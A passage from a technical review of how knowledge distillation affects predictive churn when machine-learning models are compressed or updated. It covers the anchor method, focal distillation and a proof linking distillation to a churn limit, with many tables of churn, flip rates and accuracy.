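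As a check, they distilled a second student from a different teacher and compared it with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did. Two studies used a more direct control, a student trained without any teacher. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, halved the number of layers in BERT and tested how well it judged whether one sentence follows from another. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, covered images, sound and text. In the table, the BERT results are from Xu and colleagues and the rest from Mason-Williams and colleagues, for one teacher in each setting and α = 0.9. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

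| Teacher and student | Student accuracy, without and with teacher | Churn against teacher, without distillation | Churn against teacher, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers to 6 | 81.1%, 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers to 18 | 68.0%, 70.3% | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 50 layers to 18 | 50.3%, 50.3% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Next letter of Shakespeare, smaller student | 57.1%, 57.4% | 25.2% | 21.4% |
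| Next letter of Shakespeare, same size | 57.4%, 58.1% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Spoken commands, same size | 87.0%, 88.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% |

Distillation reduced churn by at most about a quarter, and by almost nothing on TinyImageNet. In these tests, the student still disagreed with its teacher on 11% to 50% of inputs, so replacing a model with its distilled student also causes churn.

The BERT comparison best isolates the effect of distillation because accuracy was the same with and without it. On ImageNet, the distilled student was also more accurate than the undistilled one, which tends to raise agreement by itself. However, both BERT students started from the teacher's first six layers, so even the undistilled student was not fully independent of the teacher. A student initialized independently would probably have disagreed with the teacher more.

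Xu and colleagues measured "label loyalty", which is how often the student predicts the same class as its teacher, and "probability loyalty", which is how close their predicted probabilities are. They calculated probability loyalty as 1 minus the square root of a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Distillation raised probability loyalty from 84.9% to 89.5%, but label loyalty only from 87.7% to 89.2%, because many of the shifts in probability did not change the predicted class.

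In a second control, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the input. On TinyImageNet, one student trained this way disagreed with the teacher on 49.3% of images, slightly less than the properly distilled student. Softer targets can therefore improve a student, and even increase its agreement with a teacher, without passing on anything the teacher learned.

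Similar caution applies to distilled language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 0.5-billion-parameter one. On a set of arithmetic problems, the student's agreement with the teacher was 84.7%, compared with 73.7% for the same small model fine-tuned without a teacher. But the teacher solved 96% of these problems, so a student could hardly become more accurate without agreeing with it more. Distillation raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, depending on the method, which could account for the whole 11-point gain in agreement.

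*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that 20 language-model students, trained from the same starting weights on the same teacher outputs, closely resembled their teacher and one another. The comparison used numerical summaries of the models' responses, which can be similar even when individual answers differ, so the result doesn't establish that churn was low.

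### Why students deviate

Stanton and colleagues found that students deviated from their teachers even when both had the same design. They concluded that limited capacity, which may prevent a small student from representing everything its teacher computes, was not the main reason. Doubling the student's depth improved agreement by only two or three percentage points.

They then tested whether the students had seen too few examples. On an easy task with plenty of data, the student matched its teacher's predictions over 99% of the time. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and the student was trained on all 60,000 training digits and hundreds of thousands of other handwritten characters. More varied data helped much less on CIFAR-100. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best of many ways of altering the images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5%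 for ordinary crops and reflections at the same temperature.

Extra data also made the teacher harder to match during training. A 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the student's training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000. The same weights would have given an exact match, but training did not reach them.

To find out why students disagree with their teacher, Stanton and colleagues started them from weighted averages of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the average, the student settled in a different valley of the loss from the teacher and still disagreed with it often. At 37.5%, the student reached the teacher's valley and agreed with it almost perfectly on the training images. Starting from the teacher's original random weights did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%,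 compared with 77.2% for students with fresh random weights.

Compressing the teacher first and then distilling keeps the student near the teacher's final weights. When Xu and colleagues trained a quantised BERT further on true labels, its churn against the original was 10.3%. Training it on the original model's probabilities instead reduced churn to 6.0%. For a pruned BERT, the same change reduced churn from 10.9% to 6.7%. The quantised and pruned models followed the teacher much more closely than the distilled six-layer model did, though they kept all 12 layers, and the extra capacity may also have helped.

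Distillation may also do little to reduce churn when the teacher has memorised its training data. The TinyImageNet teacher had almost perfectly memorised its training images, so its probabilities were nearly the same as the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained another teacher on more heavily altered images, which it could not fully memorise. Distilling this teacher into a student of the same size reduced churn from 19.6% to 13.6%, while distilling the original teacher reduced it only from 15.3% to 15.1%.

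A higher temperature should help a student match an overconfident teacher, and Stanton and colleagues found better agreement at T = 4 than at T = 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues instead found worse agreement at higher temperatures. One possible reason is that their loss omits the factor T², so raising the temperature reduced the teacher's weight relative to the labels.

Students deviate from their teachers in systematic ways. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues compared student and teacher probabilities input by input in more than 20 settings (*On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, 2023). For images, students were typically even less confident than their teachers where the teachers had low confidence. In most language tasks, students were even more confident where the teachers had high confidence. The same pattern appeared when student and teacher had the same design, and often even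 on the training data. The comparison had no independently trained control, so it doesn't show how much closer distillation brought the students to their teachers.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to models learning strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In a linear model, training for time t recovers a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with strength λ. After time 10, a teacher has learned almost all of a pattern with strength 1, but only 63% of one with strength 0.1. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns 63% of that 63%, or 40%, so it relies even more on the strong pattern. In real networks, the teacher probably has low confidence on inputs that depend on weak patterns, and a further loss of confidence there can easily flip the prediction.

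### Copied mistakes, classes and groups

Distillation passes on mistakes as well as correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that students repeated even mistakes that only their own teacher made. In one experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues built a specific error into a teacher, and its student copied that error.

Mason-Williams and colleagues further argue that distillation favours the teacher's errors. In the Shakespeare test with models of equal size, it raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 where it was right. However, independently trained models already agree on most correct answers, so agreement has less room to rise there. Suppose a control model agrees with 90% of the teacher's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If distillation removed a fifth of the disagreements in each group, agreement would rise by 2 and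 10 points respectively, without distillation favouring errors.

Distillation can also affect classes differently. *Teacher's pet* (2021) found that it could make a student less accurate on the hardest ImageNet classes, even when student and teacher had the same design. The teacher was confidently wrong on these classes, and the student sometimes amplified its errors. This did not happen on the standard CIFAR-100 data, but it did when some classes had far fewer examples than others.

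*What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared an 18-layer distilled student with its 50-layer teacher and with the same 18-layer network trained without a teacher. For each comparison, it counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed significantly.

| Temperature | Student accuracy | Classes that differ from the small network trained alone | Classes that differ from the teacher |
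|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| 4 | 69.6% | 169 | 237 |
| 6 | 69.7% | 212 | 193 |

About 50 classes would appear to differ by chance, as in Hooker and colleagues' pruning tests. A higher temperature brought the student's strengths and weaknesses closer to the teacher's, but many classes still differed. Overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so it would not have revealed most of these differences.

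Average scores can also hide changes in how a language model treats social groups. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) tested this with questions that give no basis for choosing between two people, so the right response is to decline. Rath compared each distilled model with the same small model before distillation, not with the teacher, and also included a version fine-tuned on human-written answers to the same prompts.

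Rerunning the original models with different random choices turned between less than 1% and 27% of their refusals into stereotyped answers, depending on the model. Distillation preserved a few percentage points fewer of the original model's refusals than ordinary fine-tuning did when that model refused reliably, but there was no difference when it was unstable.

On questions that supplied the answer, one distilled model appeared to rely on stereotypes much less than it had before distillation, an improvement of 20 percentage points. But it named a person on only 60% of these questions, down from 99%. Among the questions where it named someone, the improvement was less than 5 points, and its accuracy had fallen by a third.

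## Does training on the old model's predictions reduce churn?

Ordinary retraining uses only the labels in the training data. A team can also train the new model on the predictions of the model already in service, which makes the old model the teacher and the new one the student. The aim is a student that is at least as accurate as a model trained on labels alone but changes fewer of the old model's predictions. The aim isn't compression, and the student is often the same size as the teacher but has more data or extra input features.

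### The anchor method

Cormier and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in the 2016 paper that named churn. It later became known as the anchor method. They worked with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and an old model that gives each input a score. The sign of the score is the predicted class, and its size reflects the model's confidence. Before training the new model, they replace each label y with a new target:

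- if the old model is right, target = α × old score + (1 − α) × y
- if the old model is wrong, target = ε × y

Both α and ε are between 0 and 1. The new model then learns these targets by regression, which fits numbers instead of classes.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.5 and the true label is +1. If the old score is 0.4, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. If the old score is −0.3, the old model is wrong and the target is 0.5. The target always has the same sign as the true label, so the new model is never trained toward a wrong answer. However, when the old model is wrong, the correction is weaker than in ordinary training.

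Raising α reduces churn but makes it harder for new data to change a prediction. Lowering ε also reduces churn, but the new model improves less. Cormier and colleagues derived an upper bound on a smoothed version of churn that contains the same trade-off. One term in the bound shrinks as α approaches 1, but another grows with the number of examples the old model gets wrong, and a large α tends to leave more of these examples.

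They also tried to make the first version of a model easier to replace. They trained a model on a random 80% of the examples, leaving out three to seven input features, to imitate the changes that a later update might bring. They then trained the next model on a different random draw, anchored it to the first, and continued the chain for 30 steps. Finally, they trained the version to be released on all the data, anchored to the last model in the chain. The later update is anchored to the released version. A team needs to run the chain only once, but it has to do so before the first release, so the method can't help with a model already in service.

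Cormier and colleagues tested both methods on three public datasets, which cover matching place records (Nomao), the popularity of news articles and activity on Twitter. Each update added a quarter more examples and three to seven features. The models were ridge regression, which is linear, random forests, and support-vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The table compares the results with plain retraining. Wins are positive flips and losses are negative flips.

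| Data and model | Churn, anchor | Churn, anchor and chain | Wins per loss, plain | Wins per loss, anchor | Accuracy of new model, plain and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, ridge | −46% | −46% | 1.24 | 1.40 | 93.4%, 93.4% |
| Places, forest | −17% | −17% | 1.02 | 1.13 | 94.8%, 95.0% |
| Places, support-vector | −25% | −31% | 1.70 | 2.51 | 95.1%, 95.2% |
| News, ridge | −25% | −22% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 65.0%, 65.0% |
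| News, forest | −31% | −33% | 1.07 | 1.02 | 65.1%, 64.7% |
| News, support-vector | −23% | −14% | 1.17 | 1.26 | 65.4%, 65.4% |
| Twitter, ridge | −15% | −35% | 1.71 | 3.54 | 89.9%, 90.0% |
| Twitter, forest | −14% | −23% | 1.35 | 1.15 | 96.4%, 96.3% |
| Twitter, support-vector | −30% | −30% | 1.35 | 1.77 | 96.1%, 96.1% |

Churn fell in all nine cases, by an average of 25% with the anchor alone and 28% with the anchor and chain together. In six cases, the anchor also raised the ratio of wins to losses, which makes an improvement easier to prove. For the support-vector machine on the Twitter data, it raised the chance that labelling 100 differing predictions would establish the improvement from 42% to 87%.

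In the other three cases the ratio fell. With ridge regression on the news data, the new model was no better than the old one, with or without the anchor. With the two random forests, the anchor reduced the improvement as well as the churn. On the news data, the forest improved on the old model by 0.6 percentage points with plain retraining but by only 0.2 with the anchor. Lower churn therefore saves labelling effort only if the new model keeps most of its improvement.

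### Distillation as a limit on churn

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, replaced the anchor rule with ordinary distillation and gave a mathematical argument for it. (This is Heinrich Jiang, who also worked with Bahri on label smoothing, not the Jiang who studied disagreement and calibration.)

They begin with the trade-off a team actually faces. For an input x, let p be the true probabilities of the classes, g the old model's probabilities and h the new model's. The team wants to

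minimise the expected loss of h, subject to churn(g, h) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the most churn the team will accept. Training can't work with a count of changed labels, so Jiang and colleagues use soft churn instead. For the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, the matching soft churn is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of h from g.

They propose to solve this problem by distillation. For each training example, the target is a mixture:

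target = L × true label + (1 − L) × old model's probabilities.

L is the weight on the true label, so it equals 1 − α in the standard distillation loss with a temperature of 1. Setting L = 1 gives ordinary training, while at L = 0 the new model trains only on the old model's predictions.

The proof that the two problems have the same solution takes three steps.

1. A standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, turns the limit into a price. For some price μ, the best model within the limit is also the one that minimises loss + μ × churn. Dividing by 1 + μ and setting L = 1/(1 + μ) gives L × loss + (1 − L) × churn.
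2. For a single input, the expected loss is −Σ pᵢ log hᵢ, and the divergence is −Σ gᵢ log hᵢ plus a term that doesn't depend on h. The weighted sum is therefore −Σ [L pᵢ + (1 − L) gᵢ] log hᵢ plus a constant.
3. This is the loss h would have if the true probabilities were L p + (1 − L) g. Logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best new model is h = L p + (1 − L) g.

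The distillation loss has the same minimum, because the true labels of similar inputs average out to p.

A stricter limit requires a smaller L. Jiang and colleagues also proved that L can't exceed √(2ε) divided by the typical distance between p and g (the root mean square of Σ|pᵢ − gᵢ|). If the old model is far from the truth, even a modest weight on the labels would break the limit, so the new model can learn less from the labels.

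### When does a wrong label change?

Suppose the true probabilities of classes A and B are 0.4 and 0.6 for some input, and the old model's are 0.7 and 0.3. The old model predicts A, but B is more likely to be correct. The table shows the best probabilities for the new model at different values of L.

| L | New probabilities of A and B | Predicted class | Soft churn | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
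| 0 | 0.70, 0.30 | A | 0 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45 | A | 0.047 | 0.718 |
| 2/3 | 0.50, 0.50 | Tie | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.46, 0.54 | B | 0.118 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | B | 0.184 | 0.673 |

The label changes only when L exceeds 2/3. When L reaches 2/3, the new model has achieved about 90% of the possible reduction in loss, but its prediction is still wrong. A distilled model can therefore seem to have learned much more when judged by loss than when judged by accuracy.

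The threshold depends on two leads. The old model puts A ahead by 0.4, while B is truly ahead by 0.2. The label changes when

L > old model's lead / (old model's lead + true lead) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3.

If the old model had given A a probability of 0.99, L would have to exceed 0.83. Distillation preserves confident mistakes the longest.

This is a consequence of limiting soft churn. A team that cares about the number of changed labels would want something else, as two more inputs show:

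| True probabilities | Old model | Mixture at L = 0.5 | Predicted class | Gain in accuracy if the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.525, 0.475 | A, unchanged | 80 points |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.485, 0.515 | B, changed | 10 points |

If the team could change only one label, it should change the top one, where the old model is almost certainly wrong. Distillation at L = 0.5 changes the other label instead, because correcting the old model's confident mistake on the top one would require a much larger change in the probabilities.

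Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) states the limit in terms of changed labels and cites Jiang and colleagues' equivalence for it, but the proof of that equivalence covers only soft churn.

### What else the equivalence assumes

The proof also assumes that the new model can represent any set of probabilities, and that the team knows the true ones or has unlimited data. For limited data, Jiang and colleagues proved a weaker result, that distillation comes close to the best model within the churn limit. This result requires a family of models in which the average of any two members is also a member, which isn't true of neural networks of a fixed size. The result is also about a weighted average of several models trained with different values of L, whereas in practice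 Jiang and colleagues train one model for each value and keep the one with the lowest loss that meets the churn limit.

Even without these assumptions, the distillation loss for any model and training set equals L times the loss on the labels plus (1 − L) times the soft churn on the training inputs, plus a constant. Distillation from the old model therefore penalises soft churn directly. It remains uncertain how well training lowers the combined loss, how far the agreement extends to new inputs, and how many predicted labels change.

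Jiang and colleagues expect agreement with the old model to carry over to new inputs better than accuracy does, because the old model's probabilities are a less noisy target than the labels. They support this with a bound on the gap between churn on training inputs and churn on new ones. The bound is tighter when the divergence between the two models' predictions varies less across examples.

Xie and colleagues replace the negative flip rate with a divergence that has a similar origin. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how they start with a strict limit on that rate and then relax it into a distillation term.

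### Testing distillation against seven other methods

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples, trained a replacement on those and 1,000 new ones, and measured churn on a separate test set. They repeated this 100 times for most combinations of dataset and network. The datasets included tables of records, handwritten characters, photographs and film reviews.

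They compared distillation with seven other methods:

- cold start, which is plain retraining from random weights
- warm start, which continues training from the old model's weights
- shrink-perturb, which starts from a weighted average of the old weights and fresh random ones
- mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels
- label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others
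- co-distillation, in which two new models learn from each other as well as from the labels
- the anchor method, adapted to any number of classes.

Comparing these methods is difficult because each can trade accuracy for lower churn. A model that copied the old one exactly would have no churn but would learn nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured "churn at cold accuracy". They trained models with several settings of each method, discarded every setting that was less accurate than cold start on average, and reported the lowest churn among the rest. If no setting was accurate enough, they counted the method as failing.

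The table shows some of the results. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. A dash means the method did not match the accuracy of cold start.

| Data | Cold start | Warm start | Anchor | Best of the seven | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Income | 6.3% | – | 6.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Letters (tabular data) | 23.0% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
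| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6.7% | – | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.1% | 26.9% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 47.6% | 45.8% | 44.6% | 29.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 18.8% | – | 16.7% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

Distillation had the lowest churn in every row. Compared with cold start, it reduced churn by between 24% (film reviews) and 50% (electricity), with no loss of accuracy. It adds no computation when the new model is in use, but during development the team has to run the old model on the training data and train several candidates with different values of L.

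The measure probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's best setting from its average accuracy and churn over 100 runs on the test data. A team preparing one update has a single run per setting and perhaps a small validation set, so it may choose a worse value of L, or one that produces a less accurate model than plain retraining.

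### How much of this comes from warm starting?

Warm starting is the simplest way to keep a new model close to the old one, and it needs no change to the training targets. But it often lowers accuracy. With 1,000 initial examples and the same medium-sized image network, warm starting failed to match cold starting on nine of 12 datasets.

Distillation did better on handwritten characters and similar images when the old model had been trained on 10,000 examples. There it usually matched the accuracy of cold start and, with the same network, reduced churn by roughly 8% to 19%. However, it almost never matched cold start's accuracy at detecting attributes such as glasses or a smile in photographs of faces, even with 10,000 examples. Shrink-perturb, which keeps only part of the old weights, met the accuracy requirement more often than distillation, but its churn was usually much higher.

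The code published with the paper starts the distilled model from the old model's weights by default, so the figures for distillation may include the effect of a warm start. On CIFAR-10, warm starting alone lowered churn by 4.4 percentage points and distillation lowered it by 22.9, so most of the reduction must come from the changed targets or from their combination with the old weights. Jiang and colleagues don't report distillation from random weights separately. That comparison would matter when the new model has a different design and can't start from the old weights.

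### Why distillation beat the anchor method

Both methods mix labels with the old model's predictions, but they treat the old model's mistakes differently. When the old model gets a training example wrong, the anchor method uses only a scaled-down version of the true label, without the old model's probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues showed that this can make a new model worse even if the old one is perfect. Suppose that 60% of inputs of some kind belong to A and 40% to B, and the old model gives exactly these probabilities. It predicts A, the best possible answer, but is still wrong about 40% of the inputs. With α = 1 and full weight on the labels of the other examples (ε = 1), the anchor targets are:

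- 60% of the time, the old probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4
- 40% of the time, the true label B, which is 0 and 1.

The average target is 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, so the new model would switch to the worse answer. With distillation, the average target is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B for every value of L.

The paper overstates this problem. It says the distortion disappears only if the anchor method ignores the old model or the old model is always certain, but by its own formula the distortion also disappears whenever ε = 1 − α. When both are 0.5, the average target in the example is again in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. Cormier and colleagues used these values by default, and two of the settings Jiang and colleagues tried for the anchor method also satisfy ε = 1 − α. The distortion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the anchor method lost.

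A simpler explanation is that distillation also encourages the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes. When ε = 1 − α, the anchor and distillation targets are the same, except that the anchor target omits the old model's contribution wherever that model was wrong. Each repeated mistake reduces churn, and the measure doesn't penalize it as long as the new model is accurate enough overall.

In another experiment that supports this, Jiang and colleagues started with distillation and gradually replaced the old model's probabilities with the true labels on the training examples it had got wrong, ending with the anchor method. In the two tasks they show, detecting fraudulent websites and judging attractiveness in photographs, churn at cold accuracy tended to increase as they replaced more probabilities. The old models were right on 93.3% and 69.2% of inputs respectively, so the pattern isn't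 limited to weak models. A team that mainly wants to avoid negative flips has less reason to preserve the old model's mistakes and could distill only its correct predictions.

### Where distillation did not win

The next table gives the share of dataset-network combinations in which distillation had the lowest churn at cold accuracy. All used 1,000 new examples. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to detect.

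| Data | 100 initial examples | 1,000 initial examples | 10,000 initial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of records | 52% | 84% | Not tested |
| Handwritten characters and similar images | 48% | 84% | 64% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | 96% | 79% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews | 60% | 100% | 80%, including a tie |

With 100 initial examples, distillation usually lost because it failed the accuracy requirement. On the handwritten characters and similar images, no value of L was accurate enough in 24 of 50 combinations. The predictions of an old model trained on 100 examples add little useful information for a replacement trained on 1,100, and copying them limits the new model's accuracy. Distillation also failed the accuracy requirement with the two smallest networks for film reviews.

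With 10,000 initial examples, label smoothing sometimes gave the lowest churn on the handwritten characters, though by small margins. On MNIST, for instance, churn was 2.7% with label smoothing and 2.9% with distillation. The networks are very accurate on these images, and an accurate model is nearly certain about most of its training examples. Its probabilities may therefore add little to the labels, while label smoothing still softens the targets.

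Distillation can win a high share of comparisons without solving a hard problem. On CelebA with 100 initial examples, it often brought churn close to zero. For baldness detection, churn was only 0.6% to 0.8% with cold start and at most 0.04% with distillation. Few people in the photographs are bald, so a model that calls nobody bald would be right most of the time, and its predictions would never change. On a two-class task using recordings of brain activity, distillation reduced churn from 48% to 2%. Two models guessing at random would disagree on 50% of inputs, so cold start had probably learned very little, and copying almost any fixed set of answers would have been as accurate.

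Prastalo and Jablonka avoid this problem in their tests on chemistry data by excluding datasets on which a plain model does less than five percentage points better than always predicting the most common class. Jiang and colleagues describe no such rule, so their overall win rates mix informative comparisons with trivial ones.

### From weak old models to strong ones

Most of the old models in these tests were much weaker than models in real use. Churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, so a churn of 52% on CIFAR-10 means those error rates add up to at least 52%. By comparison, the networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on the full dataset were wrong on only 6% of pictures. Results from weak models might not apply to strong ones, because strong models have fewer unstable predictions to fix.

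The table shows how much distillation reduced churn compared with cold start in tests with different amounts of initial data. Each row uses a single network.

| Data | 100 initial examples | 1,000 initial examples | 10,000 initial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 44% | 53% |
| Handwritten letters | 11% | 32% | 39% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16% | 28% | 28% |
| Film reviews | 16% | 24% | 29% |

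The relative reduction in churn grew or held steady as the old model was trained on more data. It was larger still on some CelebA tasks with 10,000 initial examples, where churn fell from 9.4% to 3.1% for detecting a smile and from 16.0% to 4.2% for judging attractiveness. These are among the most convincing results in the paper because neither task has a rare class that a model could leave out of its predictions.

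However, as the initial dataset grows from 100 to 10,000 examples across each row of the table, the old model gets better and the new examples also shrink from 91% of the training data to 9%. Staying close to the old model does less harm when there is little new to learn. The table therefore supports distillation for a small update to a reasonably good model, but it doesn't show what happens when a strong model gets a large update.

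Bigger networks also benefited less from distillation. Jiang and colleagues tested networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers with 1,000 initial examples. Distillation reduced churn by 14%, 13% and 7% on CIFAR-10, and by 19%, 13% and 12% on CIFAR-100, and still beat all the other methods. But cold-start churn was 47% to 51% on CIFAR-10 and about 89% on CIFAR-100, so these large networks had far too little data. It isn't clear whether their size or the shortage of data limited the benefit.

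These reductions are often larger than those in the compression experiments, where distillation lowered churn against the teacher by at most about a quarter. One likely reason is that the old model has never seen the new examples and can't have memorised their labels, so its probabilities on them reflect what it would predict in use. Choosing L for low churn may also have helped, as may warm starts, if they were used.

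### Forgetting during training

Adam and colleagues call Jiang and colleagues' method the best available that doesn't use ensembles, but argue that two obstacles limit it. The first is that choosing L involves a trade-off between stability and plasticity. The second is that a model's predictions keep changing while it trains, so a later training step can undo a match between the new and old models on some input.

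Adam and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which only about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images stayed correctly classified once a network had got them right. One cause is that each training step follows the average gradient over many examples, so a step that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss on some of them. To test how much this matters, they trained a small network on 1,000 SVHN images and, at each step, chose the direction closest to the average gradient that would not raise the loss on any example. This prevented many, but not all, negative flips (correct predictions that become wrong) from one epoch to the next.

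A negative flip can occur even when the loss on an example falls. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.38 and 0.22. If these become 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, the loss falls because the true class's probability has risen, but the prediction is now wrong because another class's probability is higher.

The experiment concerns flips on the training data during a single run, and both versions of the network eventually classified every training image correctly. It therefore shows how distillation could lose agreement, but not how much it loses by the end of training. Adam and colleagues propose training the new model without constraints and keeping both models in service, and they report less churn than with distillation.

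### Language models and conversational agents

Updates to language models raise a further difficulty because the new model has usually learned a great deal before it is fine-tuned. Jiang and colleagues' networks had no such knowledge unless they inherited it from the old model. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that it is hard to transfer knowledge between two pretrained models by standard distillation without harming performance. They still use distillation, but adapt it to make updated models more compatible with their predecessors.

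A study of conversational agents appears at first to contradict the case for distillation. In *Reducing Model Churn*, Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022) studied software that translates a spoken request into a structured command. Given a question about whether a drive through the mountains would require snow tyres, the model from one training run produced a request for the weather, and the model from another produced a request for road conditions. The researchers trained each type of model ten times and measured how often all ten runs produced exactly the same command, which is a stricter test than comparing two models.

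They distilled a small language model from either an ensemble of three similar models or a larger 12-layer model. They did this on the original data and again after replacing 10% of the labels at random. For each of four datasets, the table shows the share of requests on which all ten runs agreed.

| Training | TOP | TOPv2 | MTOP | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no teacher | 75.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
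| Original data, ensemble as teacher | 76.2% | 78.8% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Original data, larger model as teacher | 76.8% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| Random errors, no teacher | 71.6% | 76.0% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| Random errors, ensemble as teacher | 73.8% | 77.7% | 47.2% | 59.0% |
| Random errors, larger model as teacher | 71.5% | 74.7% | 43.6% | 58.9% |

Distillation made little difference in most cases and sometimes reduced agreement. Co-distillation did better on all four datasets.

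Distillation gave better results when the label errors were systematic. Hidey and colleagues imitated a common practice in which an earlier version of the system labels part of the training data. They trained a model on 90% of the data and used its second choices, which were nearly always wrong, as labels for the rest. Distillation from the ensemble then raised agreement on all four datasets, including from 65.1% to 72.4% on TOP. On TOPv2 it raised agreement from 70.9% to 76.6%, but label smoothing, which uses no teacher, reached 77.7%.

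These experiments measured run-to-run churn, because Hidey and colleagues compared the students with one another. They didn't test distillation from an old model, since the students were not meant to replace their teachers. A student could follow its teacher more closely without agreeing more often with nine other students on every detail of a command. Hidey and colleagues mention Jiang and colleagues' method but leave adapting it to structured commands for future work.

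Distillation from an old model also requires an old model worth copying, which the laboratories that Prastalo and Jablonka have in mind often lack. If they have one, copying it would make its successors resemble it, but would not make the old model less dependent on the particular sample it was trained on.

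## Can an update keep the old model's correct answers without its mistakes?

Ordinary distillation from the old model preserves its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Yan and colleagues objected to this in 2020 and wanted the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right, so that training would discourage negative flips without discouraging positive flips.

### Focal distillation

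Their method, focal distillation, trains the new model on the labels and adds a penalty for differing from the old model. The penalty is larger for training examples that the old model got right:

loss = label loss + (α + β × r) × distance.

Here r is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. Yan and colleagues tried two measures of the distance between the two models' outputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at a very high temperature and the squared difference between class scores, and got similar results. With their usual settings, α = 1 and β = 5, a difference gets six times as much weight on examples the old model classified correctly as on those it got wrong. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary distillation.

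The old model was an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, and the new one was another network of the same design. The old network was wrong on 30.2% of the test images. The table gives flips as percentages of all test images, and the positive flips are calculated from the published error rates.

| α | β | Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Plain retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
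| 1 | 0 | Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 1 | Distillation on correct answers only | 31.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5 | Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 20 | Focal distillation, extreme weight | 33.6% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

Focal distillation prevented nearly two thirds of the negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy. But positive flips fell just as much, as they must when accuracy stays the same. The new network was wrong on 93% of the images that the old one had got wrong, compared with 79% after plain retraining. Whatever penalty is used in training, a new model can keep the old model's correct answers and drop its mistakes only if it is more accurate.

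Yan and colleagues also replaced the 18-layer network with a more accurate 50-layer one. Focal distillation reduced negative flips (new mistakes) from 4.9% to 2.9%, but it also reduced positive flips (corrected mistakes) from 9.3% to 6.8%. The second reduction was slightly larger, so the 50-layer network's error rate was 26.3% with focal distillation, compared with 25.9% without it.

### Why not copy only the correct answers?

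Distilling only the old model's correct predictions, to avoid copying its mistakes, left more negative flips than ordinary distillation in Yan and colleagues' test (5.3% against 3.9%). They explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to reproduce its correct answers. If the old model classified a wolf as a husky, for instance, its outputs for that picture still show where it separates the two classes, and that boundary determines which other wolves it classifies correctly.

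Distillation worked best when the old model's mistakes got some weight, but less than its correct answers. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the benefit of this weighting, because raising β also strengthens distillation overall, and the published comparison has no run with an equally strong penalty on every example.

### Total churn and negative flips can disagree

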